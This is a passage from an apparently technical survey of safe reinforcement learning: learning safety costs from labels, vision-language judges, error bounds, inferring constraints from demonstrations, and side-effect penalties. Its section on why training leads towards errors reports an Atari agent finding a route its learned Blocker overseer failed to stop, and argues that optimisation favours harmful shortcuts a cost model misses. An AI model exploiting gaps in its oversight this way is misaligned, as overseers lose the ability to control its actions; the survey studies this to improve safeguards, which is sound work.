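The Lagrangian method needs a cost for each step, however, and the label covers the whole segment. If p(s,a) is the model's probability that a step is safe, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of p over its steps. The obvious approach is to fit p so that these products match the labels, but this fails for long segments. Even if every step is 99% likely to be safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004, and the updates to the network become unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's output approaches

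$$p^{*}(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

where the two counts are how often that state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if p* is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives down the main aisle in 30 safe segments and 10 unsafe ones. Then p* is 0.75 and driving there has a cost of 0. Driving past the heaters is harmless, but the robot does it in 5 safe segments and 15 unsafe ones, so p* is 0.25 and the cost is 1. A burning crate appears only in unsafe segments, so p* is 0 and the cost is correctly 1.

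With correct labels, the learned cost can be too high but not too low. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within budget under the learned cost is also within budget under the true one. The proof assumes that the labelled data include every state, which can't be true while a generator keeps producing new levels.

Overestimated costs make the agent too cautious. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, and labelling every step removes it, but both require more labels. The designer can also compensate by raising the budget by a constant δ. In an environment where a car drives in circles between two boundaries, larger values of δ improved performance. But if δ exceeds the overestimate, the agent may go over the true budget, and the designer can't calculate the overestimate in advance.

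RLSF saves labels by showing the evaluator only episodes that contain enough novel states. A hash function turns each state into a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code. A state is novel if its code has not appeared in the labelled data. Requests for labels fall as the agent encounters fewer novel states. With a budget of about 2,000 episodes, this method worked better than choosing episodes at random or choosing those where the model's predictions were least certain. If a generator kept adding levels, either the requests would continue indefinitely, or the hash would be so coarse that some new hazards shared a code with familiar states.

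### What the RLSF experiments tested

Chirra and colleagues used eleven benchmark environments and three driving scenarios: a lane change, a blocked road and overtaking on a two-lane highway. The table lists five of the benchmarks.

| Environment | Steps per label | Episodes labelled | Return with known cost | Return with learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 500 | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 |
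| Car, circling | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

RLSF achieved roughly 80% or more of the known-cost return in seven of the eleven benchmarks, and it mostly kept costs near or below the limit. The comparison disadvantages RLSF because it sets the average of six learned-cost runs against the best known-cost run.

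However, the feedback came from a script with access to the true cost function rather than from people. The tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, so the goal-reaching task used about 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per label that Saunders and colleagues recorded, one person would need 73 days without a break to provide them. Because the script's labels came from a written cost function, the experiments show that a model can recover a known rule from limited feedback. They can't test the main argument for human judgement, which is that people would catch harms nobody had written down.

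The group also trained a cost model with the simple point robot, leaving out readings such as the robot's own speed and acceleration, and then used the model unchanged to train the four-legged Doggo. In the goal task, Doggo earned 1.20 at an average cost of 37.3 with the transferred cost, and 1.45 at an average cost of 40.9 with the true one, against a budget of 40. In the circling task, it earned 2.00 with the transferred cost and 2.69 with the true one. This is good evidence that a learned cost can still work on a different robot. However, the task and the hazards stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the conjecture about striking a human, which concerns a change of task.

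*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) does not assume that the designer knows the budget. An evaluator labels only whether an episode is still acceptable at a given point. The model assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the probability that the episode is still acceptable. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so a factor of 1 gives a cost of 0 and a factor of 0.2 gives a cost of about 1.6. With scripted labels, the agents' average cost stayed below a hidden budget of 25 on all 12 tasks, even with only 1,000 labelled episodes per run.

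Human labels would contain mistakes. When the script gave wrong answers 5% of the time, the average cost for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 18.0 to 33.9, although three other robots stayed under 25. Low and colleagues also had a human label episodes in a small experiment where a simulated runner had to stay upright for 150 steps. After 100 labelled episodes, the runner succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% under RLSF. The result is encouraging for so few labels, but the runner still fell in a third of its attempts.

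Other methods reduce the labelling further. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a cost from a limited number of undesirable recordings by comparing groups of them with groups of unlabelled ones. Methods can also learn constraints from demonstrations, if people can demonstrate the task.

### Vision-language models as judges

People can't label millions of steps, but a vision-language model, which is a network trained on both images and text, could label them instead. Gemini already scores whether SIMA 2 has completed its tasks, and a similar model could score harm.

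*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang et al., 2025) argues that driving hazards depend too much on context for a simple cost function to capture. For example, a stopped school bus is dangerous to pass when its stop sign is out and children are crossing. In their system, a vision-language model gives each recorded frame a safety score from 0 to 1, based on the camera image and the car's speed. A world model learns to predict these scores, so the system doesn't have to run the vision-language model during policy training. The score supplements the ordinary cost by reducing how strongly the policy is trained to pursue reward in states that look dangerous. In simulation, the resulting policies were safer than those from the comparison methods and coped better with denser traffic.

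*ShieldVLA* breaks the judgement into separate questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters produces a number for each question, and one safe-or-unsafe label per episode is used to calibrate the weighted total of these numbers. Across five simulated environments, this method accumulated 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

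The judge itself was poor. In one environment, it scored 0.512 at telling safe frames from unsafe ones around the time of contact, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.608 after a larger model suggested extra questions. Much of the improvement in behaviour seems to come from the training method, which trains the agent to pursue reward in states rated as safe and only to recover in other states. With the same judge but an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the success rate in that environment fell from 0.54 to 0.33.

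Better behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise danger. Researchers dispute whether CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a caption, can do so. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) shows a simulated race in which CLIP's danger score rises several steps before the simulator records a collision. An early warning would be valuable, but this example is a single run.

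Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, looked for the same effect in the same racing environment and found no rise before collisions. Adding a CLIP-based term to the reward helped in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, where the share of episodes with more than four times the budgeted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in light traffic the share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Some of the gain in heavy traffic may come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

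In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) investigated what such a score measures by comparing how well each frame matched captions describing safe driving and captions describing danger. The score mainly fell when the picture stopped looking like a racing car on a track, the scene all the captions described. The gap between the two matches narrowed about 20 steps before contact, which could be mistaken for a warning, but the change was large when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference.

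A judge of this kind would be a bad fit for generated levels because it could react to any unfamiliar scene, dangerous or not. Larger and newer models may judge much better than CLIP or ShieldVLA's 8-billion-parameter scorer. To test this, researchers can add and remove hazards while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, and check whether the score changes with them.

### How much cost a small error can hide

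Suppose a cost model ĉ replaces the true cost c in episodes of T steps. Write J(π, c) for the expected total cost of policy π under c. Subtracting the two totals gives

$$J(\pi,c) - J(\pi,\hat c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t-\hat c_t\big)\Big].$$

Some errors are positive and some negative, so they may partly cancel. In the worst case they all point the same way, and the size of the total is at most the sum of their sizes:

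$$\big|J(\pi,c) - J(\pi,\hat c)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|c_t-\hat c_t\big|\Big] \;=\; T\cdot\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\big|c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big|.$$

Here ρ_π is the distribution of states and actions that π visits, which one can sample by running the policy and picking a step at random.

Let costs be 0 or 1, and let the miss rate be the share of all steps that are harmful but have a learned cost of 0. Over 1,000 steps, a miss rate of 0.5% leaves up to 5 units of cost uncounted, and a miss rate of 3% leaves up to 30. If the budget is 25, a designer could allow for the smaller error by training with a budget of 20. No training budget could allow for the larger error, because an agent with a learned cost of zero could still have a true cost of 30, even if the cost model is right on 97% of steps.

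### Why training leads towards the errors

The bound depends on the steps that the current policy visits, but designers usually measure accuracy on recordings of earlier policies. For example, a warehouse robot might carry crates the long way round, so that they never touch a heater. A cost model trained on recordings of those trips can be perfectly accurate on them without any information about fires. If the robot then learns that pushing crates to the wall earns more reward, and three crates burn for ten steps each, 30 steps in 1,000 are harmful. If the model assigns those steps a cost of 0, its miss rate rises from 0 to 3%, even though the model hasn't changed.

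Training favours behaviour with high reward and low learned cost, so it favours harmful shortcuts that the cost model misses. Saunders and colleagues saw this in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to stop it, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

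New levels cause errors in the learned cost function even if the policy stays the same. A generator may introduce an object that no evaluator has labelled, or combine familiar objects in a new way. A regret-based curriculum may make this worse by favouring the levels with the fewest labels.

### Uncertainty estimates and fresh labels

One defence is to estimate where the cost model is likely to be wrong. A designer can then send uncertain episodes to the evaluator first, or add a margin to the learned cost where uncertainty is high. TraCeS first sends the evaluator the episodes whose predicted total cost varies most relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled episodes, this kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while with random selection it exceeded 25 on two.

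Uncertainty estimates can fail on the cases that matter most. Low and colleagues note that their estimate measures the spread in one model's predictions, not the disagreement between separately trained models. Even separately trained models may give the same wrong answer if they were all trained on the same incomplete labels. Adding a margin also has a lasting side effect. Chirra and colleagues suggest that an agent avoids states with overestimated costs, so it never collects the labels that would correct them. It does visit states with underestimated costs, and those errors disappear if the evaluator sees and labels the new behaviour.

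Fresh labels are therefore hard to replace, and sometimes a few are enough. After the Road Runner failure, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

Checking a cost model also takes far fewer labels than training one. If an evaluator labels 600 randomly chosen steps, each from a different episode, and finds no missed harm, the miss rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. At 0.8 seconds per label, this takes eight minutes. The result applies only to the policy and the mix of levels that produced the sample, so the designer has to repeat the check whenever either changes. The check is also unlikely to find rare disasters. A sample of 600 steps has only a 6% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000 steps. With costs of 0 and 1, that harm adds only 0.1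 to the average episode's cost, even if it is as severe as a warehouse fire.

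## The case for inferring constraints from demonstrations

Labels work best for harms that happen often enough for someone to see them. Skilled people avoid many rarer harms out of habit. An experienced warehouse worker doesn't leave crates against a heater, and a recording of an ordinary shift reflects this even though it shows no fire and has no labels. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, uses such recordings to work out which behaviour the demonstrators were avoiding, and turns the result into a cost function.

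### Rewards that a demonstrator passed up

An action that a demonstrator doesn't take is informative if it would have earned more reward. Most untaken actions are less informative because they would usually have achieved nothing. In the warehouse level where heaters line the nearest wall, suppose a worker takes each crate the long way round to the storage bay and clears 8 per episode, when pushing them straight to the wall would clear 10. A competent person who cared only about the number of crates would have used the short route, so something about it was probably unacceptable.

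*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) makes this precise by comparing a demonstrator with other policies. A policy that gets more reward than the demonstrator must break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have done the same. If a policy gets less reward, it gives no evidence about the constraints, since the demonstrator had no reason to copy it. The paper's informal account also treats an equally rewarding path that differs from the demonstrator's as a violation, even though a demonstrator with two equally good paths has to pick one. The formal result marks only actions that would have gotten strictly more reward. Even then, many cost functions fit the same demonstrations, so the paper recovers a set of possible cost functions instead of choosing one.

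Like a human label, an inferred cost can cover harms that the simulator leaves out, because a worker who treats simulated heaters as real still takes a longer route to avoid them.

The inference depends on the demonstrator being competent and pursuing the reward that the learner assumes. If the worker didn't know about the short route, the algorithm will forbid it even though it is harmless. If the worker used the storage bay because the next shift looks for crates there, the algorithm will learn a real preference that has nothing to do with safety.

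### Why one task is not enough

Even a perfect demonstrator can mislead the algorithm by doing only one task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that earlier methods often forbid everything the expert did not do. Their criticism includes an early form of the approach, which Scobee and Sastry presented in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

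The problem arises because these algorithms select a constraint that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, and a robot in training explores. For example, a warehouse might have five aisles, A to E, with heaters only in E. The demonstrator's task takes place in A, while the robot spends a fifth of its time in each aisle. A constraint on E alone would penalise 20% of the robot's steps, while a constraint on B, C, D and E would penalise 80%. Neither would penalise any of the demonstrator's steps. The second constraint therefore separates the two behaviours much better, so the algorithm closes all four aisles, even though B, C and D are safe. The robot then can't do a later task that requires fetching something from C.

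Demonstrations of other tasks fix the problem in this example. If people also demonstrate tasks in aisles B, C and D, closing any of those aisles penalises a demonstrator, so only E remains closed. Kim and colleagues base their method on this observation. They assume that the tasks differ only in their rewards and share the same dynamics and safety constraint. Their example is a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

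### The game between policies and a constraint

With K tasks, Kim and colleagues set up a contest between K policies, one for each task, and a single cost function c:

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[G_i(\pi_E^i)-G_i(\pi^i)\Big],$$

$$G_i(\pi)=J_{r^i}(\pi)-\lambda^i J_c(\pi).$$

Here π_E^i is the demonstrator's policy on task i, r^i is that task's reward, λ^i is the price of cost on that task, and F_c is the set of candidate cost functions. G_i(π) is a policy's expected total reward on task i minus its expected total cost multiplied by that price. The sum is therefore the demonstrators' lead over the learned policies once everyone has paid for their costs. The policies try to shrink this lead, and the choice of c tries to widen it. The algorithm alternates between the two:

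1. It discards every candidate under which some demonstrator's expected cost is above zero.
2. For each task, it trains a policy with the Lagrangian method to maximise that task's reward under the current candidate, with a budget of zero.
3. It pools the policies from all tasks and all rounds so far, and picks the candidate that assigns them the most cost relative to the demonstrators. A smoothing term keeps the choice from jumping about between rounds.
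4. It returns to step 2, and at the end keeps the candidate that did best on held-back data.

In the warehouse, the first policies push crates to the wall because nothing forbids it. Step 3 then finds a cost that applies to this behaviour but to none of the demonstrations. The next policies avoid the wall but may find another shortcut that no demonstrator took, in which case the cost function grows to cover that too.

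For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a cost function under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and exceeds the demonstrator's true cost by no more than an optimisation error, which shrinks with further rounds. This holds even if the demonstrator isn't optimal. The guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour, so the learned cost may still differ from the true cost in places the policy doesn't go.

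### How many demonstrations identify a constraint

A stronger goal is to recover the true cost function. Kim and colleagues give a condition for this in a world with |S| states and |A| actions. They represent each policy as a point in |S||A| dimensions, where each coordinate is the share of time the policy spends on one pair of state and action. Policies that exactly use up the budget lie on a flat surface, and the orientation of that surface gives the cost function, up to its scale. Fixing the surface takes |S||A| independent points, so their lemma requires |S||A| distinct optimal experts, none of whose behaviour is a mixture of the others'. Each expert must also be one that would earn more reward by breaking the constraint.

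A ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has 400 state-action pairs, so even this toy world would need 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider the goal too strong because it requires the right cost everywhere, including in states no sensible policy visits.

Their alternative is statistical. Suppose tasks come independently from one fixed distribution, and the learner has to do well on average over new tasks from the same distribution. They state a bound on the number of tasks up to a constant. With the constants from their proof and costs between 0 and 1, it is

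$$K \;\ge\; \frac{(2T)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{F}_c|}{p},$$

where T is the number of steps in an episode, |F_c| is the number of candidate cost functions, p is the accepted probability of failure, and ε is the error in estimating how much more a learned policy costs than a demonstrator. Take episodes of 100 steps, 1,000 candidates and p = 0.05. The logarithm is then about 10.6, and an error of 10 units of cost per episode requires about 2,120 tasks.

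The units of ε need care. In this bound it is a total over the episode. In the theorem about new tasks, the true cost may exceed the demonstrators' by 3εT plus the optimisation error, so there ε must be an error per step. Inserting 10 would allow an excess of 3,000 in an episode that can't cost more than 100. Converted to an error per step, 10 becomes 0.1, and T drops out of the bound:

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{F}_c|}{p}.$$

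The 2,120 tasks then guarantee an average excess of at most 30 per episode, which is more than the whole budget of 25 in many benchmarks. Reducing it to 10 requires ε = 1/30 and about 19,000 tasks. The number of candidates matters much less, since increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the number of tasks only to about 31,500. The calculation also doesn't include errors from having just a few recordings of each task.

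### The ant maze

This is a worst-case bound, and Kim and colleagues got good results from ten tasks. Their test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. Each task was to get from the left side of the maze to a different square in the rightmost column. The learner received demonstrations of all ten tasks but was never given the locations of the real walls.

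After one round of the algorithm, the learned policies matched the demonstrators in reward and violations. After more rounds, the learned cost function roughly reproduced the walls of the entire maze. A network trained on a single task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks on one task each and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't work either. The advantage therefore came from fitting one constraint to all the demonstrations.

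This result supports the argument about closed aisles, but the test was easier than an open-ended setting would be. It used the same ten tasks that the demonstrations covered, all in one fixed maze, where a cost function can memorise the position of each wall. Memorisation would not be enough in a generated warehouse, where the heaters move.

### Trusting only mixtures of what people did

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, object to methods that require each demonstrator's reward to be known. In recordings of human driving, for example, the drivers have different destinations and speed preferences that were not written down. The paper's method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), uses only the knowledge that the demonstrations were safe.

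CoCoRL describes each policy by a list of features, such as the average time per episode that a robot spends near a heater. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and an unknown budget. Suppose one warehouse worker averages 20 steps per episode near a heater and none above walking pace, while another averages none near a heater and 10 above walking pace. A policy halfway between them averages 10 steps near a heater and 5 above walking pace. Its cost must also be halfway between theirs, so it can't exceed a budget that both of them meet. The same reasoning applies to mixtures of any number of demonstrations, which form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes. CoCoRL treats policies in this set as safe and all others as unproven.

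A policy that averages 20 steps near a heater and 10 above walking pace is outside the set. It may be safe, but the recordings are also consistent with a rule under which each such step costs 1 and the budget is 20. The two workers' costs of 20 and 10 are within that budget, while this policy's cost of 30 exceeds it. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that for any policy outside the set, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration is optimal and the policy is unsafe, so no larger set can guarantee safety without further assumptions.

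Each flat side of the convex set defines a cost function and a budget. CoCoRL passes these cost functions and budgets to an ordinary constrained RL algorithm, along with the reward for a new task.

### Two results against plain inverse reinforcement learning

Lindner and colleagues prove two results against learning constraints as penalties in a reward function, which would be a simpler approach. The reward function would come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from demonstrations. Both results can be illustrated with a robot that chooses between a fast route, with a cost of 1, and a slow route, with a cost of 0, on a budget that allows an average cost of 0.5 per trip.

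If the fast route earns 2 and the slow one earns 1, the best safe policy takes each route half of the time. A reward function that makes this policy optimal without a constraint must give both routes the same reward. But then taking the fast route every time is also optimal, even though its cost of 1 is twice the budget. The first result is therefore that, in some problems, every reward function that makes a safe demonstration optimal also makes unsafe behaviour optimal.

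In a second task, the fast route earns 10 and the slow one still earns 1. The best safe policy is the same. Making the routes equal requires a penalty on the fast route of 1 in the original task and 9 in the new one, so no single penalty equalizes them in both tasks. In general, tasks that share a constraint may not share a penalty that enforces it.

Kim and colleagues reply that this second result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the shared cost separately for each task. In the example, the fast route has a cost of 1 in both tasks, and the multipliers λ are 1 and 9. Their algorithm also avoids the first result, because its constrained RL step returns a random choice among the policies from all stages of training and can therefore divide its trips between the routes.

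### CoCoRL's tests and the dispute over generalisation

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in ten-by-ten grids where the agent could visit certain cells only a limited number of times. CoCoRL stayed safe when they changed the goals or how reliably the agent's moves worked, and its reward approached the best safe value as it received more demonstrations. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods they tested was safe.

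CoCoRL was then tested in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car had to go straight. In another, the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers and the test among aggressive ones. CoCoRL produced safe policies in both cases but needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. Crashes lowered the reward, and cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them, but these cars ignored speed limits and safe distances. The demonstrations were synthetic, and some of CoCoRL's safety came from having the car stop before the intersection, earning nothing, when the algorithm couldn't find a policy inside the safe set.

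Kim and colleagues argue that a learner restricted in this way can only replay what the experts did, and may do very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support this. CoCoRL did exactly as well there as a baseline that picked the best demonstrated policy for each new goal. The two tied because, when the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point of the convex set is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration.

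The driving test shows how the method can do better than replaying demonstrations. Going straight was new, but it could still resemble the demonstrated turns in the features that mattered for safety, such as speed and distance from other cars. Policies only have to match a mixture of demonstrations in their features, so coarser features allow more new behaviour but also more mistakes. If the features omit contact between crates and heaters, a policy that burns crates may have the same feature values as one that doesn't, and the guarantee fails because the true cost no longer depends only on the features.

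Lindner and colleagues' objection to assuming known rewards matters less in simulation than in real driving, because whoever trains an agent in generated levels has the reward function for each task. They still have to assume that the demonstrator was pursuing that reward. If a worker was also trying to avoid back strain, some of the constraints inferred from their recordings would reflect that aim instead of the task's requirements.

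For generated environments, the more important difference is how each method treats behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Kim and colleagues' method allows it unless reward leads the learned policies to it, which makes the method useful on new tasks but occasionally dangerous. CoCoRL forbids it unless its features are a mixture of those of known behaviour. A designer could reasonably prefer CoCoRL for a robot that will train around people, and Kim and colleagues' method for a simulator where accidents do no harm.

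### A simpler method and an argument about penalties

Kim and colleagues' algorithm has three nested layers, which adjust the policies, the Lagrange multipliers and the cost function. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the layer for the multipliers is often unnecessary. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 9 has the same effect on a policy as a cost of 9 with a multiplier of 1. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each candidate, the algorithm can fix the multiplier at 1 and learn the scale as part of the cost function. Constraint inference on a single task then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward added.

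They compared this with an established Lagrangian method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. With a few practical improvements, the simpler method earned significantly more reward before the first violation, and on most measures it violated the constraint in fewer episodes. The most helpful improvement was a term that pushes the learned cost towards zero on demonstrated steps. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different underlying RL algorithms, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the extra layer is unnecessary than that removing it helps.

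Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simplification has a drawback when the task changes. If a path through an unsafe state earns a reward of 2, a safe path earns 1, and an expert takes the safe one, the algorithm might learn a penalty of 1.5 for the unsafe state, which reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.5. On a new task where the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, the same penalty leaves the unsafe path worth 1, so the agent would choose it. A hard constraint that forbids the state would have carried over to the new task, because it applies regardless of the reward.

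Their analysis also finds an advantage for penalties: the upper bound on the number of samples needed is lower than for explicit constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000. In their grid worlds, penalties converged faster on the original task but led to unsafe policies when the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the agent's moves became less reliable, while policies learned with explicit constraints stayed safe.

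The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues had already written that a learned penalty needs rescaling for each new task, and that treating the penalty as a cost in a new constrained problem can do this. Yue and colleagues show what happens without rescaling. A designer who wants one cost function for many generated tasks can therefore learn it with the simpler method, as long as they don't leave the learned penalty in the reward.

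### Imagined violations in place of real ones

In all of these game-like methods, the robot has to try a shortcut to discover that it is forbidden. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would have to break constraints to find them. The alternative has been to use old recordings that include unsafe behaviour, which may be just as hard to collect.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, let the robot imagine its violations. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns everything from safe demonstrations and a known reward:

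1. It trains a model of the dynamics on the recorded steps.
2. It takes a recorded state, adds random noise to the demonstrator's next few actions, and uses the model to predict where they lead.
3. It does the same with the original actions and compares the two rewards, including an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
4. If the altered actions earn more, it trains the cost network to give that imagined path a positive cost.

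CF-KKT also trains the cost network to satisfy an approximate version of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions on the demonstrated steps. The best solution of a constrained problem normally has to satisfy these conditions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstration is the best safe path and the predictions are exact, any alternative that earns more reward must break the constraint at some step. The proof doesn't show which step, so the method raises the average cost along the alternative's whole path.

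They tested CF-KKT in four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape. They measured the area where the predicted and true forbidden regions overlap as a share of the total area the two cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, and the main earlier method, which also had access to possibly unsafe recordings, averaged 0.425. In the zigzag maze, a planner that used the learned obstacles violated the constraints on 9.3% of its steps, compared with 20.9% for the earlier method. On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues cut violations by 35% to 97%. For one four-legged robot, violating steps fell from about 82 per thousand to 15, and its reward rose slightly.

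This is a substantial advance for robots that learn outside a simulator. The method's imagined paths start from demonstrated states and add a little noise, so it learns most about behavior close to what people did. The paths may never include pushing crates to the opposite side of the building. Zhang and colleagues also note that the model's predictions become less reliable away from the demonstrations, and a false prediction of high reward would make the method forbid something harmless.

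### When the tasks and levels keep changing

Kim and colleagues' statistical guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. CoCoRL is safe without this assumption, but Lindner and colleagues need it to show that the reward approaches the best safe value. Open-ended training breaks the assumption by design, since its curriculum keeps moving towards tasks the agent does badly.

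An average guarantee can fail quickly under such a shift. Suppose the learned cost function works perfectly except in 1% of tasks, where it misses a hazard and this leads to an excess cost of 100 per episode. The average excess is 1, which is within a guarantee of 10. If those tasks come to make up half of the curriculum, the average rises to 50, although neither the constraint nor any of the tasks has changed. Collecting new demonstrations whenever the curriculum changes would restore the guarantee, but it could take too long. If each of the 19,000 tasks in the earlier calculation took five minutes to demonstrate, one person would need about 40 working weeks, and the curriculum would have changed again by then. Ten tasks were enough in the ant maze, so the number needed may be far smaller, but nobody has measured it for a changing curriculum.

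Inferred constraints can also fail in new levels, because the same recordings can fit several constraints. If heaters line the nearest wall in every demonstrated level, a cost for leaving crates by that wall fits the recordings as well as a cost for leaving them by a heater. In a level with heaters in the middle of the floor, the wall-based cost doesn't penalize leaving crates beside the heaters, where they can catch fire.

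New kinds of object are harder still. Suppose the generator adds forklifts, and CoCoRL's features include time spent near one. No demonstration contains a forklift, so this feature is zero in every demonstration and every mixture of them, and the robot is not allowed near forklifts. If one is parked in the only doorway, no policy in the safe set can finish the task. A cost network trained by Kim and colleagues' method would produce a number for a forklift, but its training gives no reason to expect that number to be right.

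CoCoRL's caution is useful when a designer doesn't know which contacts between objects are dangerous. The designer could give CoCoRL a feature for every pair of objects that might touch. No competent worker lets a crate touch a heater, so the feature for that pair would be zero in every recording, and the robot would have to avoid the contact. This is easier than writing the costs, because the designer only lists what could matter, and CoCoRL infers what is acceptable from the demonstrations. But the robot would also avoid every harmless contact that didn't occur in the recordings, and the number of demonstrations in Lindner and colleagues' convergence bound can grow exponentially with the number of features.

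Choosing the demonstrations well would help with both problems. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that keeps a statistical estimate of the constraint and its uncertainty at each point. The algorithm finds the most uncertain point on the estimated boundary, then requests a demonstration with a start and goal chosen so that the best path should touch the boundary there. This recovered constraints more accurately than random starts and goals did, both in simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter and on a real seven-joint robot arm.

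Qiu and colleagues choose only the start and goal within one environment, but a generator could vary the entire level. To learn whether workers are avoiding the wall or the heaters, the designer could generate a warehouse with a bare wall and heaters in the middle of the floor, then ask a worker to clear the crates. One such recording might be more informative than hundreds from the original layout. The designer would still have to suspect that the two explanations differ, or use an uncertainty estimate good enough to detect the difference.

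People cannot demonstrate some levels. For example, no person can show a two-legged walker how to move its joints over an obstacle course that POET has just evolved. Where people can do the task, open-ended training is supposed to produce agents that do it better. Suppose a robot discovers a safe route that clears 9 crates, one more than any worker has managed. An algorithm that treats reward that demonstrators left uncollected as a sign of danger will tend to forbid that route until someone demonstrates it or tells the algorithm that it is safe.

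## The case for penalising side effects instead of listed hazards

Written rules, labels and demonstrations all come from someone who knows about the hazard. A programmer has thought of fire, an evaluator has seen the flames, or a worker has learned to keep crates away from heaters. Some researchers want a cost function that doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the hazard. It would penalise an agent for any disruption to its surroundings that its task doesn't require.

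The case for penalising side effects starts from the fact that nobody can list every possible harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare this difficulty with the frame problem in early AI research, the challenge of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought about credit cards.

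Turner also explains why a general penalty could protect things the designers forgot. Spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. A robot that stays able to achieve many goals will therefore tend to stay able to achieve the right one, so the designers can still correct their mistake.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a further reason, taken from earlier research: people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is probably for the worse. This reason is weaker in a generated level, where a program chose the position of every object.

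Penalties of this kind subtract a measure of disruption from the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here s′ is a baseline state representing the undisturbed world, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β weights the penalty. A designer could also use d as the cost in a CMDP and set a budget for total disruption. β then acts as the Lagrange multiplier, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note.

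### Three baselines and how they mislead

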